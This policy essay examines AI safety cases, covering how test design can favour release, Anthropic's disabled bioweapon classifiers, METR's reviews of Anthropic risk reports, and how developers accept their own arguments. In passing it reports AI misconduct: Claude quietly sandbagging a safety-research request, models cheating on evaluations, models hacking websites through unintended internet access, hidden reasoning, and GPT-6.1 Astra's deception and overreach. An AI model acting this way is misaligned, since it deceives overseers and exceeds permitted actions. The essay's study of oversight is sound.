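*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan, discusses a criticism of safety cases by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. According to the paper, Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm people's reasoning about risk, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

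Feakins and his colleagues reply that a safety case is for collecting evidence about risks, provided that the work starts with the design and continues until the system is retired. They think Greenblatt's objection fits the way AI researchers have adapted the method, mostly to justify a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm. Tests, such as firing birds at it, are only one part of the argument that it is safe. Engineers in every other safety-critical industry would reject an argument that relied only on testers finding nothing wrong at the end.

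A developer that wrote a safety case early in a frontier model's development could consider options that are gone later. Before training, it could ask whether to change the training methods so that the model learns less about weapons. Before adopting a new architecture, managers could ask whether it would improve performance but make the model's reasoning unreadable to monitors. Once the model exists, the developer can only decide whether to add safeguards, retrain it or hold it back.

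Feakins and his colleagues also point out that supporters justify safety cases for AI by citing how safety cases have performed in other industries. If AI developers borrow the name without the methods, that record is no longer a reason to trust the result. The document may then be "paper safety", an exercise that confirms what its authors already believed.

Starting early does not fully answer Leveson's objection, because even on the first day a team can want its design to be safe. But it does make problems cheaper to deal with. Changing a training plan costs far less than withdrawing a model, just as rerouting a duct on a drawing costs far less than grounding a fleet. Anthropic's pilot led the company to revise its training methods so that later models would reveal more of their reasoning, but the change came too late for Opus 4.

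Early arguments about AI models would also be weaker than early arguments about engines. An engineer can calculate the load on a fan blade before anyone builds it, but developers often cannot predict what a model will be able to do until they have trained it. A safety case that began with the design would still have to rely heavily on tests near the end of development, and the developer would usually choose those tests.

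### How an honest author can choose a favourable test

A developer who never lies can still win approval for many dangerous systems by choosing how to test them. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow explained how in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate and must report whatever the investigation finds. A prosecutor who wants convictions does best with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of whom are innocent, despite knowing how the investigation works and reasoning correctly from the result.

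The same method works for a developer that wants its models released. Suppose 90% of models are safe, and a judge approves a model only if the test result makes it at least 95% likely to be safe. The developer designs a test that every safe model passes, along with a share q of the dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 900 safe ones and 100q dangerous ones pass. The judge approves them if

900/(900 + 100q) ≥ 0.95.

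The largest q that meets this condition is 9/19, so about 47% of dangerous models pass. If the judge demands 99% confidence, the largest q is 9/99, so about 9% pass.

A developer might create such a test by choosing how hard its testers try to draw out a model's abilities. A thorough effort would expose every dangerous model, while a lighter one would expose only about half of them, and neither would make a safe model look dangerous. The developer could choose the lighter effort, describe it accurately and report every result. The judge would then correctly calculate that 95% of the models that pass are safe.

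The judge gains almost nothing from this test. A 95% standard makes sense for a judge who thinks releasing a dangerous model does 19 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. If B is the benefit from one safe model, the 900 safe models bring 900B and the 47 dangerous ones do 893B of harm, so the judge would have done about as well by refusing every model. In the earlier 1,000-model example, impartial tests that passed only 450 safe models and 10 dangerous ones would produce a net benefit of 260B, assuming the same benefit and harm per model.

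If the judge can commit in advance to demanding 99%, the developer has to design a better test to get anything approved. Only about nine dangerous models then pass, and the net benefit rises to about 727B. A judge can therefore do better by announcing a standard stricter than the minimum it would accept.

These figures depend on strong assumptions, some of which favour the developer. They assume that the developer can design any test at no cost and wants every model released, and that the judge cannot order a different test. Real tests are cruder. If the best available test passed every safe model and 20% of the dangerous ones, a model that passed would be about 98% likely to be safe, and a judge who demanded 99% would approve nothing. A developer that expected to pay for any harm its models caused might also want a test that caught more of the dangerous ones.

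Other assumptions favour the judge. The developer chooses the test before it knows the results and cannot hide them afterwards. The judge also knows how many dangerous models the test misses. Readers of a real safety report seldom know this, and a judge who mistook the lighter test for a thorough one would believe that every model that passed was safe.

The result also depends on what the judge believes beforehand. If only 70% of models were safe, a judge who demanded 95% confidence that a model was safe would let through about 12% of the dangerous ones. If 95% or more were safe, the judge would approve every model without a test. Similarly, the people who signed the Nimrod's safety case were already convinced that the aircraft was safe, so almost any document would have been enough.

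### The classifiers that were switched off

Even an unbiased author who chooses good tests can rely on something false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report.

Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected some of its models, including Opus 4, which it released that month, with classifiers, programs that block conversations that could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, so the argument for releasing it depended on such safeguards. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback on their answers. Over eleven months, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

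The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking conversations. It also stopped the system from recording the conversations they would have flagged, so Anthropic lacked the record that would have revealed the problem.

Outside companies recruited and vetted the contractors. Many of these companies could not have screened out even someone with only basic technical training who wanted to build a known weapon. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of them before April 2026.

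Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the others, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

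The gap still weakened Anthropic's earlier argument. The company had published a risk report in February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, without considering the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. It has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low, and concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

A stricter burden of proof would not have helped in February, because nobody writing the report knew there was a question about these platforms. The evidence for the safeguards looked better to them than it was. A reader could have asked whether the classifiers covered all traffic, but the company would probably have given the wrong answer in good faith.

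Mowshowitz points to another failure that bears on the August report, in which Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably reveal a badly misbehaving model. In 141,006 test runs, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks better of the company for publishing its failures. An outsider would probably not have found the classifier gap without the raw transcripts, so this case also supports having developers write their own reports, as long as they keep checking old claims and correct them in public.

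### Evidence produced by AI systems

Anthropic's reassuring conclusion about the contractors depended heavily on Claude Sonnet 5, which read the 133 million exchanges. People read fewer than a hundred transcripts, so if the model had missed a dangerous conversation, staff would probably have missed it too.

Developers increasingly rely on AI in this way because there is too much material for people to read. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor what other Claude models do inside the company, and human researchers review roughly 50 cases a week. AI systems also write much of the code for experiments, including safety experiments.

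Anthropic asked a Claude model to review its August report. The Next Web reports that Claude Mythos 5 had access to internal documents, messages and code, and finished in 24 minutes. It began by disclosing its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them without fixing the problems. The review was useful, but its frankness doesn't show that the model reported everything it found.

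A model may also hold back on safety work without telling anyone. In a controlled experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones, and researchers learned this only three days later, when they read its notes.

Mowshowitz questions whether Claude should have complied with such a request, since people could also use the results to do harm. But he thinks that if Claude was going to refuse, it should have done so openly. Researchers can plan around an open refusal, for instance by doing the work themselves.

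Poor work of this kind makes release easier to justify when the evidence comes from a search for danger, because a bad search can produce the same result as a good search that finds none. If an AI agent makes a weak attempt to draw out another model's abilities, that model looks less capable than it is, and if the agent makes a weak attempt to get past a safeguard, the safeguard looks stronger than it is.

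A developer that uses such results therefore has to show that the AI system made a real effort. The developer could hide known faults in the material and check how many the system finds, or have people repeat a random sample of the work. It could also give the system matched tasks, some described as safety research and others as ordinary research, to see whether the system does worse on the safety tasks.

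## When a reviewer grades the argument

A developer that checks its own argument, or has its own AI systems check it, does not have to persuade anyone else. An external reviewer can ask questions the developer overlooked and can remain unconvinced by the answers. METR, the research organisation that compared the developers' safety frameworks, published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, each after the models it covered were in use.

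### The sabotage reports

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), came out on the same day as the pilot report on Claude Opus 4. METR had read the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place the model below a danger threshold. It also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions the argument depended on and asked the company to confirm each one.

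One assumption was that training had not taught the model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any training pressure to do so was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider who read only the finished report would have had no reason to doubt the first answer.

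METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have learned misaligned habits that it could follow without writing out any reasoning, in which case Anthropic's tests could miss them. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, mainly because Anthropic had improved its report in response.

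Much of the review still depended on trusting Anthropic. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into the new model. These methods could improve an honest developer's argument, but they would not have protected the reviewer from a developer that set out to deceive it.

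In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but had two main objections. First, Opus 4.6 might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, and METR knew of misbehaviour that those tests had not caught. In its own measurements of the model's abilities, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models in exactly the same way. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do, and relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff.

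METR dropped or downgraded some objections because of information Anthropic gave it privately. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people had done a basic check of those. This reassured METR, but readers of the public report could not judge the explanation.

METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't have that evidence yet. A proof-first rule would therefore make the reviewer's job harder than METR's was, unless the developer first released the model to a small group of users.

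### A conclusion that held and an argument that failed

METR's next review, in May 2026, shows most clearly what the burden of proof changes. It covered the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on models that automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe this way was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not establish it.

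Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. It used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields because it understood that field best. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools.

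The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. But a 40% chance could not support a claim that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

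The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The danger threshold was named in the title, and employees read at the start that their answers would be a main input into deciding whether the model had reached it. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR did not think it was wrong to mention the survey's purpose, but thought the framing could lead people to understate what the model could do.

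Five of the 16 employees nevertheless gave a more worrying answer at first. Three thought the model was likely to reach the threshold within three months, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify what they meant. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had a lower opinion of the model on reflection. METR saw summaries of these conversations and had no reason to believe that Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But Anthropic questioned only the worrying answers, so an employee who had wrongly ticked "unlikely" would not have had the same chance to reconsider.

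One of the five never gave a new answer to the question. Anthropic judged that this person "was clearly answering something different", and its report said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, the accurate result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", which in the 1,000-model example corresponds to grading an unclear result as clear.

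METR treated the survey's small size as a minor issue. Even if the 15 employees had been a random sample of a large research staff, their unanimous agreement would still be consistent with up to about 18% of the staff disagreeing. In the first round of answers, 31% had disagreed.

METR was also sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Employees who had spent little time with a new model would find it even harder to estimate what the model could do with better tools.

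Even a perfect survey would have left another gap, because Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR pointed out that AI could greatly speed up progress before it could do that, for example by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people chose the direction. METR also thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but said that Anthropic needed to argue for this explicitly.

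METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. METR's own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do this kind of research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR wrote that with only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

The report's conclusion held but its argument failed, and by then customers had been using the model for about three months. Under a proof-first rule, a reviewer who received the same report in February should have rejected it, even without believing that Opus 4.6 was dangerous. Under the default-release rule, the failed argument had no effect on the model's release. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements. Those edits would make the report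 more accurate, but they could not fix the answer scale or the framing. METR still criticised both in a second version of its review, which took the expected edits into account.

Underwood noted that in trials, evidence from either side can satisfy the burden of proof. Someone deciding in May could therefore have combined METR's evidence with Anthropic's and found Opus 4.6 safe enough, but much of that evidence did not exist in February. So the effect of a proof-first rule depends on what the developer can show when it wants to launch.

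If METR was right about the risk, refusing Opus 4.6 in February would have been a false refusal. The refusal could have been short, because outsiders can test a model before its release and Anthropic could have repeated the survey with better questions. The company also had examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which it later showed METR. METR considered this information meaningful, though not enough without outside evidence. A reviewer with the power to refuse would have given Anthropic a reason to put its best evidence in the report from the start.

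The review itself could have caused a longer delay, since METR started on 6 March and published on 8 May. By then, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the report nor the review covered. If every release had to wait two months for a review, developers would lose much of the benefit of a model they expected to replace within the year.

METR's grading scale would also need to change before a regulator could use it under a proof-first rule. METR calls an issue critical only if it would make its reviewers disagree with the conclusion. It found no critical issues in May, but wrote that it might have found some without the outside evidence. On this scale, a poor argument avoids the worst grade if reviewers agree with its conclusion, whereas a regulator would need to fail it.

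### What METR saw and what the public could read

Anthropic's next Risk Report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web. METR reviewed two parts of it with very different levels of access.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review relatively lightweight, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. They made small changes to the wording and method after hearing from the company, but did not change their conclusions.

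For the section on automated research, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI.

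METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Anthropic's danger threshold for automated research was a doubling of the speed of progress, so METR's estimate was almost exactly at the threshold. METR rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low but thought they might already have crossed that threshold.

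With this access, METR could compare the private version of Anthropic's report with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, which supports the public wording, but it also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public version therefore presented an unclear result as a negative one. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

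Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The review may have influenced this announcement, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that Anthropic had told investors earlier in the week of the review that it might meet the threshold imminently.

Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could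 not discuss.

The public figures alone were not enough to determine whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. Using Anthropic's index of test scores, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. But Cotra noted that the company had redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing acceleration to AI.

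Anthropic had a safety reason for the redactions as well as a commercial one, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could help competitors speed up theirs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Officials who read the full version in confidence could check the reasoning without revealing it to competitors.

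Over the five reviews, METR's access and Anthropic's rights over the text changed considerably:

| Review | METR's main sources | Anthropic's rights over METR's text | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers, one staff interview | Could check the text before publication; made no changes | Five months after the release of Opus 4 |
| March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor point | About five weeks after the release of Opus 4.6 |
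| May 2026 | Risk report, private supplement, survey questions | Could redact or veto; made no redactions | About three months after the release of Opus 4.6 |
| October 2026 | Internal version of the risk report | Could redact or veto; made no redactions | About three months after the report's cut-off date |
| November 2026 | More than eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence | Nearly four months after the report's cut-off date |

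Reviewers may soften a criticism to get it published, even if the company never uses its veto. Throughout the March and May reviews, however, Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed that the review was missing if the company had blocked publication.

### Reviewers inside the company

Anthropic also asks its own staff to challenge its safety arguments. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of its Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the pilot report, and the company published their review alongside the work of Bowman and colleagues. Internal reviewers can read everything without a redaction process and can start before a model's release. Anthropic showed METR drafts of the team's reviews in 2025 and early 2026, which helped METR see where the team had doubts.

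But internal reviewers work for the company whose argument they are judging. Anthropic also had its February report reviewed internally, and the miscounted survey answer was still in the report in late April. The internal reviewers may have missed the mistake or raised it without getting it corrected. Either way, the mistake became public only because of an outside review.

In its August report, Anthropic placed Claude's review of the misalignment section after its own overall assessment of the risk. The company called Claude's criticisms fair and published them without fixing the problems. An author can do this whenever the reviewer, human or AI, can only comment. Claude may also share blind spots with the Claude models it is assessing. In March, METR had recommended that Anthropic use several different AI models for important automated reviews and have people check their judgements. This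 would reduce the chance that one system misses a problem or covers for another.

In late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders access closer to what internal reviewers have. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues started their review before this announcement, so the older terms applied.

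OpenAI described similar agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks might protect a secret or give the company time to fix a security problem, but it could also keep a warning from the public until after a launch.

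Embedded reviewers can test a developer's claims directly as well as read its arguments. In March 2026, a METR employee who had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring published the results, which included several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research. Such tests can correct a safety argument that overstates how well monitoring works.

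METR had also tested some models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so outside testing before a launch is already possible. A safety case requirement would need to move review of the developer's argument to the same stage, so that someone checks whether the test results justify the release.

### METR's independence

Anthropic compared METR's embedded staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change what it does. METR is a nonprofit that needs Anthropic's permission to enter and can do no more than publish what it finds.

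SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026) that METR is not independent of Anthropic. Critics have raised similar concerns since 2023, when METR separated from the Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, had recommended about $1.5 million in grants to that centre in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, was then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives. He later joined Anthropic and, with three others, wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed.

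METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment. The company did give it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised funding commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it does not appear to need Anthropic's money. After the pilot review, METR wrote that it had an informal understanding with Anthropic that the company's checks were meant to protect confidential information, not to approve METR's conclusions. METR wanted to end the general veto, and Anthropic has now given up that veto for the embedded staff.

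These answers address money and editorial control better than personal ties or access. METR could no longer do its most valuable work at Anthropic if the company stopped cooperating, so it has a reason to avoid a complete break. So far, its reviews do not seem written only to please. METR said publicly that Anthropic's February argument was inadequate, and in November it challenged the company's account of its own threshold.

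METR has nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement in every review where the two assessed the same level of catastrophic risk in detail, from the pilot to the November review. Either an excellent reviewer of low-risk models or a lenient reviewer would have agreed this often. Telling them apart would require comparing the reviewers' verdicts with an independent measurement of the risk. Nobody can yet measure catastrophic risk from AI in that way, but economists have done it for pollution.

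### An experiment with paid auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the environmental regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested another arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

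- The factories could no longer choose their auditors, who instead received random assignments.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but according to independent measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false reading would satisfy the regulator.

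The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more truthful under the new ones, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones cannot explain the whole improvement. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

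A similar improvement would make a large difference in the 1,000-model example. If developers grade half of the unclear results as clear, they release 30 dangerous models under a proof-first rule, and half of the rule's gain remains. If better reviewing cut that share by 80%, to one unclear result in ten, they would release 14 dangerous models, and 90% of the gain would remain. This only illustrates the size of the effect. Nobody has run such an experiment on reviewers of AI safety arguments.

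The clearest lesson for AI is that developers should not choose and pay their own reviewers. METR refuses payment, which removes one of the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced. But Anthropic still chooses its reviewers and what they can see, so a reviewer may want to keep its access much as an auditor wants to keep a client. A regulator could assign reviewers and guarantee their access. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can do this work and some already have close relationships with developers.

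Back-checking would suit the numerical parts of a safety argument. Suppose a developer reports 100 test results and five are wrong. A reviewer who reruns 20 tests chosen at random has a 68% chance of catching at least one error. The developer does not know which tests the reviewer will rerun, so it has a reason to check all of them.

The dispute over Anthropic's February report was about what its survey could establish, so rerunning tests would not have exposed the report's main weakness. A regulator can't check a reviewer's judgment the way a second engineer can check a pollution reading, because no instrument measures whether an argument is convincing. The regulator could instead have two teams grade the same argument without seeing each other's work. If they often disagreed, the regulator would know that the result depended heavily on the choice of reviewer.

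The results on pollution also depended on enforcement. Gujarat's regulator could punish factories that exceeded a fixed legal limit, so more truthful reports gave the factories a reason to clean up. Paying and assigning AI reviewers differently might produce more honest reviews, but a developer that could ignore those reviews would have less reason to change its models. The experiment also changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much any one of them would achieve alone.

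### Hearing the case against release

Even an independent reviewer usually starts from the developer's document and may accept its framing of the problem. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators also consider a "risk case", which argues that a system's risks are unacceptable. The regulator would then hear the strongest arguments on both sides, as a court does. This would partly answer Leveson's worry about confirmation bias, because someone's job would be to look for reasons to reject the developer's claims.

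Haddon-Cave's "risk case" was only a new name for the safety case, whereas Clymer and colleagues want a second document that argues against the safety case.

Safety engineers object that a good safety case should already contain the arguments against it. The people who write it are supposed to look for hazards, report unfavourable evidence and explain why the system is still safe enough. Some methods require them to record every serious doubt about a claim, called a defeater, and resolve it before relying on that claim. If critics write a separate risk case, developers may feel free to treat their own document as advocacy and leave the unfavourable evidence to the critics. The engineers who know most about a hazard might then do less to investigate it.

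The February report on Opus 4.6 gives some support to both views. A conscientious author would have put the five worrying answers at the centre of the argument and explained why they did not change the conclusion. An opponent would have had a stronger reason to emphasise them, and would also have asked why the most reassuring option covered every chance below 50%.

A critic working only from public documents would have missed some of the best evidence. Anthropic had disclosed the five original answers in its system card, but METR learned through private correspondence that one employee had never given a new answer. The survey questions were also private. Anyone writing a risk case would therefore need the kind of access that embedded reviewers now have, and enough time to use it before launch.

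A regulator could require both a safety case, with its weaknesses listed, and a risk case written by people who do not work for the developer. The risk case would cost more and might take weeks to prepare, so regulators could reserve it for models whose test results leave the most doubt, because who bears the burden of proof matters most for those models. Regulators would still need someone to decide between the two cases, which the developer currently does.

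## When the developer accepts its own argument

METR found in May 2026 that Anthropic's argument about automated research had failed, but Opus 4.6 stayed on sale because no rule required anyone to act on the finding. If sales had depended on a favorable review, the finding would have stopped them. At frontier developers, the company's managers decide whether to accept a safety argument, whatever its reviewers concluded.

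### Three sets of rules

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since July 2026, Anthropic has its own experts draft each risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The report and criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans to develop and deploy models can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report and the decision afterwards.

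The board and the trust have to approve the report only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This gives the riskiest decisions the most scrutiny, but it also discourages managers from being candid. They can decide alone if they conclude that the risk is very low, but they need two more approvals if they admit that it is high and argue that competitors' models would pose most of it anyway.

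The Responsible Scaling Officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, and receives reports that staff have broken it. One person therefore helps to write the standard and to decide whether the company has met it. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were right. For a report like the one METR criticised, the organisation could confirm that the right two people had approved it without assessing whether its argument held up.

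Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, not with each release. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it concludes that an unreleased model its staff are using poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so staff can use the model before the analysis is published. The next risk report must discuss whether such decisions still look reasonable.

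When the policy calls for a full outside review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. By then, the chief executive and the officer have usually accepted it. Anthropic hopes eventually to complete outside reviews before the board considers a report.

The policy sets no general consequence for a failed argument. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, but it promises to delay only in two situations that depend on its competitors.

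In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that version 3.0 of the policy has no gate a model must pass before deployment. Anthropic promises a good argument and also decides what counts as one, and he thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough to it. But he acknowledges that a government with a veto over releases could misuse that power as leverage, and he knows of no process that everyone could trust.

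According to Mowshowitz, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic sees an advantage in risk reports that cannot block anything, because the people writing them can be more honest. Some support for this comes from METR's concern that the framing of the staff survey encouraged reassuring answers. But a company that protects its report writers this way still has to base the release on some argument, and the people who make that argument will face the same pressure.

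Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with California's law and the EU code, also requires a written justification for accepting the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it.

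OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, so unclear evidence on that question counted against the model. But OpenAI presents this as an example of its past caution and does not promise to do it every time.

OpenAI's rule for a failed argument is firmer than Anthropic's, although OpenAI itself decides what level of risk is acceptable. AI Lab Watch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

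Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind can make a model that has reached a danger threshold generally available only after the company's own governance body finds the safety case for that threshold adequate. This condition applies only once the company has concluded that the model reached the threshold. The company also extended these safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

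| Developer | Who accepts the argument | Main document | Rule for internal use | If the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable or riskier models | Published analysis can follow internal use | The same two people decide; a promise to delay applies only in two situations involving competitors |
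| OpenAI | Senior leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Written justification for accepting the remaining risk | Safeguards during development for models at the Critical level | No deployment until further safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| Google DeepMind (2025 rules) | A corporate governance body | Safety case for each threshold the model has reached | Review before large-scale use of models that could speed up AI research | No general release |

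### The model OpenAI held back

A developer that judges its own safety arguments can still reject one. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back for further directions.

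Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial cost. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. No American regulator could have ordered the company to withhold it.

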